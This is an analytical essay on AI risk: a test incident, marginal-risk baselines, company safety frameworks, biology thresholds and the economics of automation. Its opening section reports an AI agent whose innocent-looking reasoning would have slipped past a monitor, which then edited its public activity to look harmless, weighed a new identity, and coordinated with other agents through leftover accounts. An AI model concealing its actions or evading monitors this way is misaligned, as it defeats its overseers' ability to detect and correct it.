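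An AI's mistaken reasoning can also hide a failure. Many developers use automated monitors to check a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent, but that reasoning looks innocent if the model has wrongly concluded that its target is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident.

A visible mistake doesn't always end the attempt either. When somebody publicly questioned the code in the July incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. This makes the coordination in premise 4 easier to imagine, although the agents were working on a task AISI had set and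 weren't conspiring against people.

People sometimes notice an AI's failure and keep using it anyway. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners briefly took it down, and after they restored it, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Institutions that are supposed to slow AI down may not do so if the product is popular.

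The response to the July incident was better. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access in its tests, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent while it works. An AI's early mistakes are a much better safeguard when someone is watching for them. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's cybersecurity agency, told Scientific American that the common fault in 2026's testing incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

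### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

If small failures teach people to prevent large ones, preventing the small ones may have a cost. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, push this idea to an extreme. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a broken ankle into a death. Their argument about AI has the same form:

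1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

The conclusion is that we shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers find this highly implausible themselves, and present it as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, though they think other definitions would work too. The July incident wouldn't count under their definition.

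Safety work can make the first failure more damaging by delaying it, yet still reduce the total damage from repeated failures. Suppose, as an invented example, that a failure this year would do $1 billion of damage, and that this amount grows by 20% a year. If the chance of failure is 50% each year, the first failure does $1.25 billion of damage on average. If safety work halves the chance to 25%, the first failure tends to come later and does $2.5 billion of damage on average. But if failures can happen repeatedly, the same safety work halves the expected damage over ten years, from about $13 billion to $6.5 billion. Postponing the first failure is therefore harmful only if that failure ends everything, or if an earlier and smaller one would have led people to prevent the rest.

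Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection about a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village means that the first successful attack will be bigger, but saving it is obviously right. They answer that AI disasters may not follow a fixed schedule like this, because the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. This answer relies on people learning from the smaller disaster. Yet Cappelen and colleagues argue elsewhere, against critics who hope to learn from each failure, that human organizations may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. Both views can be true if people learn a little, but the less people learn, the weaker the case for allowing the smaller disaster.

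Optimists reject premise 1. If the chance of failure starts at 10% a year and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 19%. The three philosophers reply that safety measures always depend on fallible people and devices, so the chance can't keep halving. They add that near-perfect safety takes fine control, whereas a powerful system can do damage at random. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall to zero, but they don't show that failure is certain within any period that matters to people now alive.

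Others accept that AI will fail and would try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, but warn that some could delay the failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that their argument is harder to apply to measures that both make failure less likely and limit the damage when it happens. Monitoring an AI agent is much like this, since it can stop a harmful action early and limit the damage from one already under way.

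People can also learn from early failures without giving up safety measures, by testing AI where its mistakes can do little harm. AISI turned off Mythos 5's filters to find out what it would do, and ordinary users never had access to that version. However, the model's internet access left a gap in the test's protections.

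## How does the choice of baseline change an assessment of catastrophic risk?

Tests such as AISI's can show what a model does, but a company or a government still has to decide whether the risk is small enough to release it. Driverless cars can be judged by their crash record, but a record of engineered epidemics would come too late, so assessors ask how much a model adds to what dangerous people can already do. The answer depends on which people the assessors have in mind and what those people would use without the model.

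### One model, five baselines

In an example with invented figures, a company wants to know whether its new model would help a novice make a dangerous virus. It asks novices to attempt a harmless project of similar difficulty, and 6% of those who use the model succeed. Under the company's rule, a model fails if it raises the success rate by more than three percentage points. The company could instead set an absolute limit on the chance of a catastrophe, such as 1 in 1,000 per year. It expects one serious attempt every 50 years, so the yearly chance is 0.02 × 0.06, or 1.2 in 1,000, which is above that limit.

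| Baseline | Baseline figure | New model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a search engine | 2% succeed | 4 points higher | Fails |
| Novice with last year's AI | 4% succeed | 2 points higher | Passes |
| Novice with a rival's model | 5% succeed | 1 point higher | Passes |
| Trained expert without AI | 30% succeed | 24 points lower | Passes |
| Absolute limit | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1.2 in 1,000 a year | Fails |

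Comparing the model with a search engine measures everything AI has added, while comparing it with last year's AI measures only the latest improvement. The rival's model is the right comparison for predicting what would happen if the company cancelled its release, because novices would use it instead. An expert is an odd comparison for a model that helps novices, because few would-be attackers can hire a virologist, and a model much worse than a virologist may still be the best help they can get.

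The absolute limit also counts risk that existed before the model. With search engines alone, the yearly chance would already be 0.4 in 1,000. The yearly chance also depends on how many people try. If the model's reputation encouraged twice as many attempts, it would double to 2.4 in 1,000 with no change in the success rates.

### Marginal risk

The first three comparisons measure marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a method for assessing it. They were writing about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, sets out the six steps:

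1. Specify the threat, including who would do what to whom.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the risk that the open model adds.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The great strength of this method is that it counts only the harm a model adds to what was already possible. If a library book explains how to do something harmful as well as a model does, withholding the model protects hardly anyone and deprives honest users of a useful tool. The fifth step is easy to forget, but it matters because a model that doubles the number of fraudulent emails adds little harm if existing filters catch nearly all of them.

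Kapoor and colleagues found that studies of misuse often seemed to disagree because they had covered different steps. They judged the marginal risk to be low in some cases. For several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to tell, which isn't evidence of safety.

Assessors also have to choose what "already possible" includes. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* summarises an earlier policy brief from the same group, which suggests comparing open models with either closed models or pre-existing technologies. An open model that only matches closed models adds little risk compared with them, but may add a lot compared with pre-existing technologies. Even the comparison with closed models has to allow for safeguards, because the owner of a closed model can ban a user or fix a weakness, but nobody can recall weights that thousands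 of people have downloaded.

### How small increases add up

The main objection to marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose that novices succeed 2% of the time with a search engine, and that each new model multiplies the last one's success rate by 1.2. The company keeps its three-point rule and compares every model with the previous one.

| Release | Success rate | Rise since the previous release | Rise since search engines |
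|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 3rd | 3.5% | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 6th | 6.0% | 1.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 10th | 12.4% | 2.1 points | 10.4 points |

All ten models pass, although novices are now six times as likely to succeed. At one release every two months, ten releases take less than two years. If the company had kept the search engine as its baseline, the sixth model would have failed.

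Competition has the same effect. If five companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would hardly reduce the risk, even though withdrawing all five would reduce it a lot. Marginal risk may be a fair measure of what one company's decision will change, but a government that can regulate all five needs to look at the total risk.

Society's defences can improve between releases, so a sixfold rise in novices' success needn't mean six times as many disasters. But an assessor who looks only at the change since the last release can't tell whether the defences have kept up.

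One remedy is to freeze the baseline at a particular year, which prevents the gradual rise. But the comparison becomes harder to test as the years pass, since researchers would have to find people willing to work with outdated tools. And once every model on the market exceeds the threshold, the frozen baseline no longer distinguishes a slightly more dangerous model from a vastly more dangerous one. It works better for deciding when to introduce safeguards than for deciding whether to release the next model.

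### Limits on the probability of harm

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss the alternative of limiting risk directly. A risk threshold is a maximum acceptable level of risk, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a given number of deaths, while a capability threshold concerns what the model can do. They observed that AI companies had defined capability thresholds but didn't seem to use risk thresholds, which are common in other industries.

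Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator's guideline is less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers can estimate such small probabilities because they know how often pumps, valves and sensors fail, and can combine these rates into an estimate for the whole machine. They can also check their estimates against decades of minor failures.

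The US nuclear regulator judged what risk was acceptable partly by comparison with the risks people already run. Under its safety goals, living near a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a person's risk of dying in an accident.

People assessing AI risk have much less evidence. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000. The alternative is to multiply several estimates, such as how many people want to cause a catastrophe, how many of them would use the model, how many would get past its safeguards and how many would then succeed. If each of these four estimates could be off by a factor of three, the result could be off by a factor of 81. Unlike valve failures, attacks are also deliberately aimed at the weakest safeguard.

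Koessler and her colleagues therefore favour using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and test for them. The second step still relies on uncertain probabilities, but the company has to defend them openly.

A limit on each model doesn't limit the total either. If 20 models each add a separate 1 in 1,000 chance per year, the combined chance is about 2% a year and 18% over ten years. The total would be lower if the same few criminals would use one model or another interchangeably.

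### What companies compare their models with

AI companies' safety frameworks rely mostly on capability thresholds, but each one has a baseline somewhere in the wording. The strictest test of a framework is what happens when a rival behaves recklessly:

| Framework | Baseline for biological weapons | Can rivals' conduct relax a requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For known weapons, no stated year; for novel weapons, a world with only the AI of 2023 | Yes for its recommendations to the industry, no for its own minimum protections |
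| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with the tools of 2021 | Yes, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The harm people with low to medium resources could do without the model | Possibly |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Risk levels that each company defines for itself | Not under its main test, which concerns the model's own risk |

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says it dropped this promise because, if one company paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the protections it will maintain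 whatever its rivals do from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, places protections against chemical and biological weapons in the first group, including filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who has access, and security against theft.

Anthropic's policy makes it harder to excuse a release by pointing to marginal risk. If Anthropic releases a model partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish how it made the comparison, and must still say when its own model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. Where the comparison plays a major role, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision, not just its executives. Comparison with rivals can also make the rules stricter, because Anthropic promises to delay an extremely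 capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong protections that it hasn't yet matched.

OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other company. The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the other company's level. But if every company followed the same rule, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the most careless one.

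Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Its reasoning is much like Anthropic's. Securing one model against theft achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable one elsewhere.

Companies can sign the EU code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Each company sets its own risk levels in advance, which is the code's weak point, and releases a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. The code allows a lighter assessment for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one. The earlier model must generally have been fully assessed, or have been on sale before the code came out, so a company can't build a long chain of models that it has only compared with one another.

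The choice of baseline matters outside biology too. Anthropic's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research is met if progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as it was without much help from AI. In July 2026 the company clarified that a speed-up compared with a hypothetical world without AI tools isn't enough if overall progress is constant or slowing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports a November estimate that progress had sped up 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The interval includes 2, so the estimate neither proves nor rules out a doubling, and the conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof. The day after releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of the models it expected to build next.

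### Does beating virologists show that a model is dangerous?

Biology has the clearest comparison between AI and experts. The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced by Jasper Götting and colleagues in 2025, has difficult questions about practical laboratory work, such as what went wrong in an experiment. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the correct ones. Virologists averaged 22%, even though they could search the internet and their questions were chosen to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and outperformed 94% of the experts on the questions those experts had answered.

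This doesn't show that o3 could help someone start an epidemic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an entire attack. In the trial with 153 novices, leading models from the same period didn't bring the novices to the level of virologists.

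Scoring below the experts wouldn't show that a model is safe either. Virologists who score 22% can still grow viruses, so the score doesn't measure how much of the work someone can do. A model may also score badly because it refused to answer or because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. And a model that performs worse than a virologist could be enough for a novice if it corrects the mistakes that would have stopped them.

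An AI system and the experts it is compared with may also have answered different questions. Beam's developer used a version with 279 questions but ran only 107 of them, because the other 172 need images. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. It would be unwise to compare that score with an average from experts who answered different questions, some with pictures.

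### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic's thresholds depend on what people could do with a model rather than on its test scores. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The baseline is a team that has, for example, only the best AI of 2023.

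The two thresholds therefore use different people as their baselines, and a model can cross one without crossing the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

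The modest difference from Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence that the newer model is also below the threshold unless one knows how far below it Mythos 5.1 was, and Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.1 there "with some uncertainty". A better reason is that the disqualifying weaknesses have persisted. If a model can't replace a specialist because its judgement is poor, a successor with equally poor judgement can't either, however many releases have come in between.

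A model below the threshold can still be dangerous. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same series, hadn't crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Partly for this reason, Anthropic doesn't rely on the threshold alone, and it released Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards although the model was below CB-2.

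Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two share an underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic again decided that the model hadn't crossed CB-2. Part of the evidence, which Mowshowitz quotes, came from an exercise in which people used the model for 16 hours on one of two stand-in tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths.

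By one comparison, Mythos 5.2 made a large difference. In one task 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the time allowed without it, and in the other 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5, seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. The 15-day estimate would be more alarming if "without Mythos 5.2" meant with an older model than if it meant with no AI at all.

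The results were poor by an absolute standard. No report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best overall came from a team of bacteriophage experts. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant. A tool that saves an expert three weeks but can't distinguish good ideas from bad ones isn't yet a substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's decision therefore seems reasonable on this evidence.

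Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it. He writes that "the frog continues to boil", and he isn't convinced that these methods would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's assessments of misaligned AI, which describe what has changed since the last model. Each change may be too small to overturn the old conclusion, even when the changes together would. But Anthropic has revised at least one such conclusion upward. In July 2026, it assessed the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low", and by September it described the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low".

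More frequent tests might help, but MCNAIR's outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 points out that Anthropic's CB-2 judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive exercises. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Anthropic could also name, before the next exercise, a feasibility score that would count as crossing CB-2. Outsiders could then tell whether the model had fallen short of the standard or the standard had changed.

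## When does it pay to replace a worker with an imperfect system?

An employer deciding whether to replace a worker can usually measure wages, error rates and at least some of the cost of a mistake. This makes its calculation easier than that of an AI company deciding whether to release a model, which may have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The retailer in the refund example made a simple version of the employer's calculation and paid no one to check the AI's answers.

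### The employer's rule

For each case, replacing the worker pays if

system's cost + system's expected error cost + cost of checking < wage + worker's expected error cost

where the expected error cost is the error rate multiplied by the cost of one error. Suppose a worker costs $20 a case and gets 2% of cases wrong, while a system costs $1 and gets 6% wrong. If an error costs the employer $200, the worker's total is $24 and the system's is $13, so the system wins although it makes three times as many errors. If an error costs $1,000, the totals are $40 and $61, and the employer should keep the worker. The break-even point is $475 per error.

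Adding a reviewer can make the system cheaper than the worker. If each error costs $1,000 and a reviewer checks each case for $8 and catches half the errors, the system's total cost per case falls from $61 to $39, just below the worker's $40. But the employer could have the worker's cases checked too. If the reviewer also catches half of those errors, the worker's total falls to $38, making the worker cheaper again.

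| | Error costs $200 | Error costs $500 | Error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | $24 | $30 | $40 |
| Worker with check | $30 | $33 | $38 |
| System | $13 | $31 | $61 |
| System with check | $15 | $24 | $39 |

On these figures, the system alone is cheapest if an error costs less than about $267, the system with a check is cheapest between that and $950, and the worker with a check is cheapest above $950. These results depend heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. If automation bias leads her to catch only 40% of the system's errors, the checked system costs $45 a case at $1,000 per error, and the worker would be cheaper with or without a check.

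The check may not always cost $8 either. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, object that earlier models gave human review a fixed price, whereas a hospital or a fraud department has a fixed number of experts, and every case sent to them delays the others. If a reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour and 5 arrive per hour, the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals gives an average of 12 minutes from a case's arrival to its completion. That average rises to an hour if 9 cases arrive per hour, and to ten hours if 9.9 do.

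Wang and Rachev prove that as the queue of cases awaiting human review grows, the cheapest policy is to let the system decide riskier cases by itself. When the system becomes less reliable, the cheapest policy is to send more cases to people. A sudden fall in reliability can therefore fill the queue when reviewers are most needed. Beyond a certain point, the queue grows without limit under any policy that maintains the safety standard. These results assume an idealised manager who knows at once that the system has got worse, whereas a real manager may find out only through complaints.

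### When somebody else pays for the errors

The employer's rule includes only the employer's own costs. If an error does $1,000 of damage and customers bear $800 of it, the rule includes only the remaining $200.

| | Employer's cost per case | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | $24 | $40 |
| Worker with check | $30 | $38 |
| System | $13 | $61 |
| System with check | $15 | $39 |

The employer chooses the unchecked system and saves $11 a case, but customers lose an extra $32, so society is $21 a case worse off. The employer also won't pay for the check, which costs $8 and prevents only $6 of the employer's own losses, although it would save $30 altogether. If the law made the employer compensate customers in full, the employer would keep the worker and pay for the check.

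The same gap can stop an employer from buying a system that is better than the worker. If another system cost $25 a case and got only 0.5% wrong, the total cost to everyone would fall to $30 a case. But the employer's own cost would rise from $24 to $26, so it wouldn't buy the system.

Calling the whole $20 wage a cost to society also assumes that the worker would otherwise do something else worth $20. If she spends a year looking for work, society saves less than the employer does.

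Self-checkout similarly shifts part of the cashier's work to unpaid shoppers, who scan and bag their own groceries. An automated phone menu saves the company money on staff, while the caller spends time pressing buttons. In Brown, *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, the economist Daron Acemoglu says that US airlines keep investing in such services because they face little competition. Companies would lose more business through bad service if customers noticed the errors and could easily switch.

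### Why mediocre automation can hurt workers more

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo count self-checkout and phone menus as so-so technologies. Companies may buy them because they shift costs to customers, because even a tiny gain is worth having, because they hope to collect data and improve the systems later, or because they believe the hype. Acemoglu's example of hype is Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California car plant, which Elon Musk later called a mistake.

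Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain the danger with a model in which production consists of many tasks. Making a shirt, for instance, involves design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales, and either people or machines can do each task. Technology then affects the demand for workers in three ways:

- The displacement effect: machines take over tasks from people, so a smaller share of income goes to workers.
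- The productivity effect: production becomes cheaper and expands, which raises demand for workers in the tasks that machines haven't taken over.
- The reinstatement effect: new tasks appear in which people have the advantage, such as app development after computers arrived.

In the model, tasks run from N − 1 to N, and machines do all those up to I. In the simplest version, workers' share of income is N − I. Automation raises I and lowers the share, while new tasks raise N and the share with it. Total wages are

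total wages = value added × workers' share

where value added is what the industry earns after paying for its materials. In an example with invented figures, automation cuts workers' share from 60% to 54%:

| | Value added | Workers' share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100 million | 60% | $60 million |
| So-so automation | $102 million | 54% | $55.1 million |
| Excellent automation | $120 million | 54% | $64.8 million |
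| So-so automation with new tasks | $104 million | 58% | $60.3 million |

Excellent and mediocre automation take over the same tasks, but only excellent automation raises income enough to increase total wages. Value added has to grow by about 11% here before workers as a group recover what they lost. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry more about mediocre technologies than "brilliant" ones. Even if total wages rise, the people who lost their tasks can become poorer.

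In the employer's example, when an error costs $200, the system reduces the cost of a case from $24 to $13. If the system itself had cost $11 per case instead of $1, the total would have been $23, and the employer would still have replaced the worker. The worker loses $20 of pay per case either way, but the more expensive system reduces the saving that could lower prices or pay for other work from $11 to $1.

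Taxes can make so-so automation more attractive. Suppose that $4 of the worker's $20 is payroll tax, and that an untaxed machine does the work equally well for $18. The employer saves $2 with the machine, even though it uses $18 of resources and the worker cost only $16 before tax. Acemoğlu and Johnson (2023) therefore argue in *Rebalancing AI* for equal tax rates on hiring people and buying equipment. They also point out that a company hires according to what one more worker would add, so automation can raise average output per worker without giving the company a reason to hire.

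The three effects follow mathematically from the model's assumptions, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of American history is an estimate. They attribute the slow growth of labour demand over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weak productivity growth. They couldn't observe displacement directly, so they inferred it from changes in each industry's labour share that other causes didn't explain. They then compared the results with separate measures of automation.

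### Acemoglu's forecast and his critics

Acemoglu predicts that AI will fully replace less than 5% of work over ten years, in a July 2026 essay published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He thinks AI is still far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs, and that organizations will take a long time to adapt to it. Accuracy alone wasn't enough for the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was 95% accurate by 1997. Consumers gained little from it for two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems.

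Acemoglu calls the 5% figure "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* (2026), and expects AI to add about 1.5% to GDP over the decade. He told Fortune (2026) that really large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubts is near.

He was more alarming on American television in October. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu* reports his worst case, in which unemployment could triple in ten years if governments and businesses do nothing. Tripling any unemployment rate above 2.5% adds more than five percentage points, so this would probably require AI to replace more work than he expects. He also said that the AI transformation is happening in one or two years, which is hard to reconcile with an essay that predicts slow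 effects. Perhaps he means that companies are adopting AI quickly but will take much longer to profit from it. That would be bad for workers, since displacement would come before the productivity effect.

Acemoglu and Johnson cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could add 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth every year for ten years, roughly ten times Acemoglu's total. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Hampole and colleagues in which productivity gains and moves to other work largely offset the jobs lost to AI. That research covers AI that companies had already adopted, so it can't show what happens when agents take over longer tasks.

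Another reply is that so-so automation may be temporary. Acemoglu accepts this for self-checkout, which he thought might become efficient in 10 or 15 years. An employer who automates early may also learn how to do it well. But cashiers lose their jobs at the start, and the gains may never arrive.

Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against an attack in The Economist but still calls his proposals "all too vague". That seems unfair as a description of his proposal for equal tax rates, but his broader advice to build AI that helps workers is harder to apply, because the same program can help one employee do more and lead the employer to do without another.

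His 5% forecast relies partly on his argument that AI isn't reliable enough to replace whole jobs. But his own theory implies that an employer doesn't need great reliability where errors cost it little or someone else bears the cost. The forecast also depends on how fast AI improves, and METR's time horizons have been growing quickly.

### The human–AI substitution principle

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, turn the employer's rule into a theorem. Moving a task from a person to AI reduces an organization's costs if and only if

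C_AI + λR_AI < C_H + λR_H

where C is the cost of using the AI or the person, R is the risk, and λ is how much the organization cares about risk. The AI's risk is a weighted sum of three parts: unreliability, legal trouble and damage to reputation. If λ is 1 and R is the expected cost of errors, this is the employer's rule, with checking counted as part of C.

The proof is simple because costs in the model add up. Moving a little work to the AI changes the total cost by the difference between what the AI and the worker cost for that work. The cheapest choice is therefore to give the whole task to whichever costs less, so a small fall in the AI's price can cause a sudden replacement. Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that change could be gradual if costs didn't simply add up or if tasks depended on one another.

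Their main assumption about AI is that the cost of making it more capable rises no faster than pay rises with skill. Highly skilled workers can therefore be the most vulnerable to replacement, if an AI can do their work at all, because they are the most expensive to employ. In a job where errors bring heavy legal penalties, the risk of AI errors can outweigh even a large saving in pay.

Banerjee and Singh illustrate the theorems with a professional services firm. An analyst costs $101,500 a year including risk, and an AI costs about $41,000, of which $30,000 is for risk. The AI's risk would have to triple before the analyst was cheaper. They loosely based some of the figures on published wages and prices, but didn't estimate them from a real firm. A sceptical employer would also want proof that an AI costing about $11,000 a year before risk can do an analyst's work, which the example assumes.

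The same example predicts that middle managers are the most likely to lose their jobs. The firm would save most by replacing its chief executive, about $174,000 compared with $104,000 for a middle manager. But Banerjee and Singh multiply each saving by a score for how feasible the replacement is, which they set at 1 for middle managers and 0.25 for the chief executive. The prediction therefore comes largely from scores they chose. They prove only that the risk could peak in the middle of the hierarchy under certain conditions.

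The model includes only risks to the organization, so harm to a customer counts only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a bad reputation.

### When the last gains in accuracy cost most

Banerjee and Singh's employer gives the whole task to one side. Li and colleagues let the employer choose how much of it to automate. If W is the pay for the part of the task that AI could do, r is the share of that part the AI takes over, and K(r) is the cost of a system good enough to do so, the employer wants the lowest value of

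(1 − r)W + K(r)

Making AI more accurate takes more data, more training and larger models, and each improvement costs more than the last. In an example with invented figures, the work costs $100,000 a year without AI:

| Share the AI takes over | Cost of the system | Remaining pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 90% | $38,000 | $10,000 | $48,000 |
| 100% | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

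Going from automating 80% of the work to 90% costs $8,000 and saves $10,000, so it pays. Automating the last 10% costs $22,000 and saves only $10,000, so a person should do that part.

Li's team estimated these costs for computer vision, AI that interprets images. They trained an image model in 80 ways, repeating each 50 times. On a task with two possible answers, a small system could automate 80% of the work. A system with a model 20 times as large, four times as much data and five times as much training could automate 91%. For 420 visual tasks, the team combined results like these with wage data and a survey of 3,778 people who knew the occupations.

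If each company had to build its own system, only 10.8% of the visual work, measured by pay, would be worth automating (8.4% partially and 2.4% fully). More than 99.99% of companies wouldn't automate any of it, because most are too small to recover the cost of development. If a single system could serve everyone in the US who does the same task, 99.6% of the visual work would be worth automating (95.8% fully). That work would still account for less than 4% of all American pay, because most work isn't visual.

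Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best choice even in the long run. Their figures support this much better for companies acting alone than for shared systems. They treat a system shared across the whole economy as an upper limit, but AI developers already sell the same language models to customers in many industries. The estimates don't cover language models, though Li and colleagues expect the economics to be similar.

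These percentages are estimated from data under the simplifying assumptions that wages stay fixed, no new tasks appear, and the time people spend on a task falls in proportion to the uncertainty the AI removes. A language model first estimated how complex each task was, and researchers then checked those estimates by hand.

Li and colleagues also require the finished work to be as accurate as a typical worker's, because they think less capable systems are unlikely to replace people. But an employer who loses only $200 per error may accept worse work for much less money. Including such cases would raise their estimate of how much automation is worthwhile.

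A small company may also turn down a system that never makes a mistake. If the system costs $50,000 to set up and the company has only 1,000 cases for it, setup alone costs $50 per case, more than twice what the worker charges. Being better than the worker is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for replacement.

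## What work is left for people if AI does every task better?

The price an employer pays for AI depends on what else the same computers could be doing. If other companies will pay more for the computing time, the employer may find it cheaper to hire a person, even for a task that AI does better. People could therefore keep some work if AI did everything better, but that work might not pay enough to live on.

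### Comparative advantage

In an example with invented figures, people and AI can both produce analysis, such as engineering studies, and care, such as help for elderly patients:

| | Analysis per hour | Care per hour | Analysis given up for each unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 units | 4 units | 0.5 units |
| AI, using an hour of computing | 10 units | 5 units | 2 units |

AI is better at both analysis and care, but it must give up two units of analysis to provide one unit of care, while a person gives up only half a unit. Because the person gives up less, they have a comparative advantage in care.

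Suppose a town has 100 hours of people's time and 100 hours of computing, and needs 400 units of care. If AI provides the care, it uses 80 hours of computing, and the remaining 20 hours and all of the people's time produce 400 units of analysis. If people provide the care instead, AI can spend all 100 hours on analysis and produce 1,000 units. Having people provide the care therefore gives the town two and a half times as much analysis and the same amount of care, even though AI is better at providing care.

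### Why pay can fall anyway

Nobody will pay a person more than the price of the computing that would do the same work. AI needs four fifths of an hour to provide the four units of care that a carer provides in an hour, so her hourly wage can't exceed four fifths of the price of an hour of computing. She can earn at most $40 an hour if computing costs $50 an hour, and at most $4 if it costs $5. Her comparative advantage is the same in both cases, because it depends only on what she and the AI can produce.

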